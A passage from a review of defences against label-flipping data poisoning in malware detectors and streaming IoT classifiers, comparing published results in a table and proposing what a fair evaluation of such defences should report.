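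The last column, which measures how well the detector ranks malware above harmless files regardless of the threshold, hardly changed. But the detector's decision threshold rose from 0.60 to 0.79 in the most harmful attack, and false alarms fell. Much of the lost detection therefore seems to come from a threshold that had moved too high. An operator might recover that detection by resetting the threshold on trusted files, without having to find any false labels.

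With a detection rate of 95.6% and a false-alarm rate of 15.5%, the three-model filter has a break-even level of 14%, more than twice the highest poisoning level in the study. At a poisoning level of 5%, rejecting the files it flags would leave about 0.3% of the remaining labels wrong, while flipping the labels of those files would leave about 15% of all labels wrong. These figures come from applying the formulas above to the two published rates. Dolejš and colleagues didn't test relabelling, and their design allows for sending doubtful files to an analyst.

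The model that examined a file's structure caught 94.2% of the poison on its own. The model that looked at byte patterns caught 25.0%, and the one that looked at text and libraries caught 18.4%. Adding these two models raised detection by 1.4 points and probably caused much of the loss of clean data. The structural model was wrong on 5.7% of held-out files. If an operator used it alone to check labels, and it was wrong equally often on clean arriving files, the break-even poisoning level would fall from 14% to 5.7%.

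The 95.6% figure applies only to the files with eight additions of each type. Dolejš and colleagues report no combined filtering rate for the 2.85% attack, which did the most harm, and no accuracy for the detector after filtering. The study therefore shows that the filter can remove conspicuous poison, but not how much of the detector's performance it restores.

### Five streaming classifiers with and without adversarial training

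The *Online AutoML* study by Nwokoye and colleagues is one of the few to combine streaming classifiers, a label-only attack and a defence. The attacker replaced labels at random, and the defence, adversarial training, also trained on a copy of each batch to which it had applied the same attack. Accuracies, in per cent, were as follows, with the undefended classifier first in each pair:

| Classifier | No labels changed | 40% changed | All changed |
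|---|---|---|---|
| Hoeffding tree | 94.2 → 5.8 | 94.2 → 5.8 | 5.8 → 5.8 |
| Hoeffding adaptive tree | 94.2 → 94.2 | 94.2 → 5.8 | 5.8 → 70.3 |
| Adaptive random forest | 94.2 → 12.3 | 83.9 → 7.6 | 5.8 → 5.8 |
| Leveraging bagging | 89.8 → 42.9 | 19.1 → 29.6 | 5.8 → 54.3 |
| Streaming random patches | 93.6 → 11.2 | 28.6 → 15.3 | 5.5 → 90.6 |

The defence made four of the five classifiers much worse when no labels were changed, and did not affect the fifth. When 40% were changed, it improved only leveraging bagging. It did well only when the attacker had changed every label, at which point an operator could instead reverse all the predictions.

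The undefended scores of 94.2% are also less impressive than they look, because a model could get them by always predicting the common class. *A Lightweight Concept Drift Detection and Adaptation Framework for IoT Data Streams* (2021) treats the same dataset as a two-class problem and gives the split as 94% to 6%. If the common class made up 94.2% of the test data, a model that always predicted it would have an accuracy of 94.2%, a precision of about 0.888 (0.942 × 0.942, averaged over the classes in proportion to their size) and an F1 score of 0.914. Nwokoye and colleagues report exactly these values for three of the five classifiers without an attack. A model that always predicted the rare class would get the score of 5.8%, with a precision of 0.003.

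These classifiers can do better on this dataset. In *PWPAE*, Yang, Manias and Shami (2021) tested similar ones on a 1% sample without an attack and reported accuracies of 95.5% for a Hoeffding tree and 97.5% to 99.0% for the ensembles. In *Evasion Attacks on Cost-Utility-Based Adversarial Training for Online AutoML in IoT Networks*, Nwokoye, Zaheer and colleagues (2026) reported 98.6% to 99.4% for the same five types of classifier after adversarial training, although they measured this on records the models had already learned. Their attacker altered features when the model was in use, and the extra training copies kept their true labels.

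In the poisoning study, the extra copies apparently had flipped labels, which would explain why the defence did best when the attacker had flipped every label, because a second flip undoes the first. Nwokoye and colleagues also tested the defence against an attack that added noise to the features and left the labels alone. With no poisoning, the arriving data should have been the same in both experiments, so only the copies added by the defence would have differed. Defended accuracy was between 68.6% and 94.8% with noisy copies, but between 5.8% and 42.9% with label-flipped copies for four of the five classifiers. This strongly suggests that the defence's own false labels did the damage.

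If the defence flips the label of every copy, true and false labels cancel out at any poisoning level. A Hoeffding tree could then have tied class counts in its leaves and always break the ties in favour of the same class, which would explain its 5.8% in all three columns. This explanation is an inference, because the paper says only that the defence generates the extra sample with "the same assault methodology". Printing the labels of the copies while running the published code would show whether it is correct.

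The highest accuracy with the defence was 90.6%, for streaming random patches. Always predicting the common class would give 94.2%, and a higher F1 score too (0.914 against 0.904). Assuming two classes, the accuracy and precision of streaming random patches imply that it recognised only about 15% of the rare class. The paper's conclusion that its findings "affirm the effectiveness of adversarial training" is hard to support for label flips, and the paper acknowledges in its discussion that the defence didn't reduce their effect consistently.

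The drift results have a similar problem. Nwokoye and colleagues found that no drift alarm coincided with a flipped label in any trial. But when every training label is flipped, any alarm raised on the training data must coincide with a flip. The detectors were presumably run on other data. If so, the lack of overlap doesn't show whether they can detect flips.

### Comparing the defended results

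The table below lists results with a defence in place from the studies discussed so far, roughly in order of poisoning level. A dash means there is no comparable figure for clean data. All the data came from stored collections. Dey and Islam used fixed training sets, as did Paudice and colleagues, while Dolejš and colleagues retrained once. The other experiments presented the data in sequence.

| Study and defence | Poisoning level | What the attacker changed | Result without → with the defence | Clean data lost |
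|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dey and Islam, deletion by neighbour score | 3% | Labels, chosen to plant a backdoor | Backdoor success 95% → 53.6% | At least 2.5% |
| Dolejš and colleagues, agreement of three models | 6.7% | Features and labels, crafted to evade detection | 95.6% of poison removed, no accuracy given | 15.5% |
| Collinge and colleagues, minimum probability | 10% | Features, chosen to do harm | Error on two digits 25% → about 12% | — |
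| Wang and colleagues, slab filter | 10% | Features and labels, chosen to do harm | Lowest error of three filters | Usually 10% or 30% at the best thresholds |
| Seetharaman and colleagues, slab filter with influence | 10% | Features, chosen to do harm | 66% → 78% on digits, compared with the slab alone | 2% to 57% across datasets |
| Paudice and colleagues, neighbour relabelling | 20% | Labels, chosen to do harm | Error 2.8 to 6.0 times the clean error → close to it | — |
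| Korycki and Krawczyk, robust drift detector | 5% to 25% | Labels, at random | Apparently 58% → 76% of clean accuracy kept | None discarded |
| Zhao and colleagues, RAD | 30% | Labels, at random | 83.5% → 85.5% on cluster tasks | — |
| Younesian and colleagues, QActor with 5% queries | 30% | Labels, at random | 54.9% → 76.0% on CIFAR-10 | — |
| Kim and colleagues, Self-Purified Replay | 40% | Labels, at random | 18.5% → 43.0% on CIFAR-10 | — |
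| Bang and colleagues, relabelling with semi-supervised learning | 40% | Labels, at random | 55.4% → 59.2% on CIFAR-10 | — |
| Nwokoye and colleagues, adversarial training of a forest | 40% | Labels, at random | 83.9% → 7.6% | None discarded |
| Wang and Feizi, voting among 24 monthly models | Any level, within a time limit | Features or labels, in any way | Some predictions guaranteed, accuracy slightly lower | None discarded |

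A higher poisoning rate in the table does not necessarily mean a more harmful attack. The rows at 30% and 40% all use random flips, which a classifier can partly average out, while the attackers who chose their poison carefully altered between 3% and 20% of the data. Only two studies, one by Dey and Islam and the other by Paudice and colleagues, changed labels alone and chose the flips to do harm, and neither used streaming data.

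The size of a gain also depends on how much accuracy the undefended classifier lost to poisoning. In the tests by Khan and Abusaqer, random flips lowered the random forest's accuracy so little that even a perfect defence would have gained almost nothing, whereas it would have gained several points with the linear models. The help available to the defender also varies widely between studies, from no trusted data to expert answers for 5% of each batch. Half the rows have no figure for the clean data lost.

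A fair test of a correcting defence would report at least the following, for the same classifier with and without the defence:

- Accuracy at a poisoning level of zero, next to the score of a model that always predicts the most common class. This shows what the defence costs on an ordinary day, and would have exposed the problem in the *Online AutoML* results immediately. Further levels should lie on both sides of the expected break-even.
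- Accuracy for each class, measured on labels the attacker hasn't touched. A defence can lose a rare class, or rescue one, with hardly any change in overall accuracy.
- The number of false corrections, again by class, together with the detection and false-alarm rates at every poisoning level. Researchers who flip the labels themselves know which ones were clean, so this costs them almost nothing.
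- Results against an attacker who knows the defence and chooses flips that it will accept. For a defence that compares labels with a model's predictions, that means flipping the examples the model already gets wrong. The attacker should also be able to stop for a while, so that the test reveals how much harm the defence does when it has nothing to correct.
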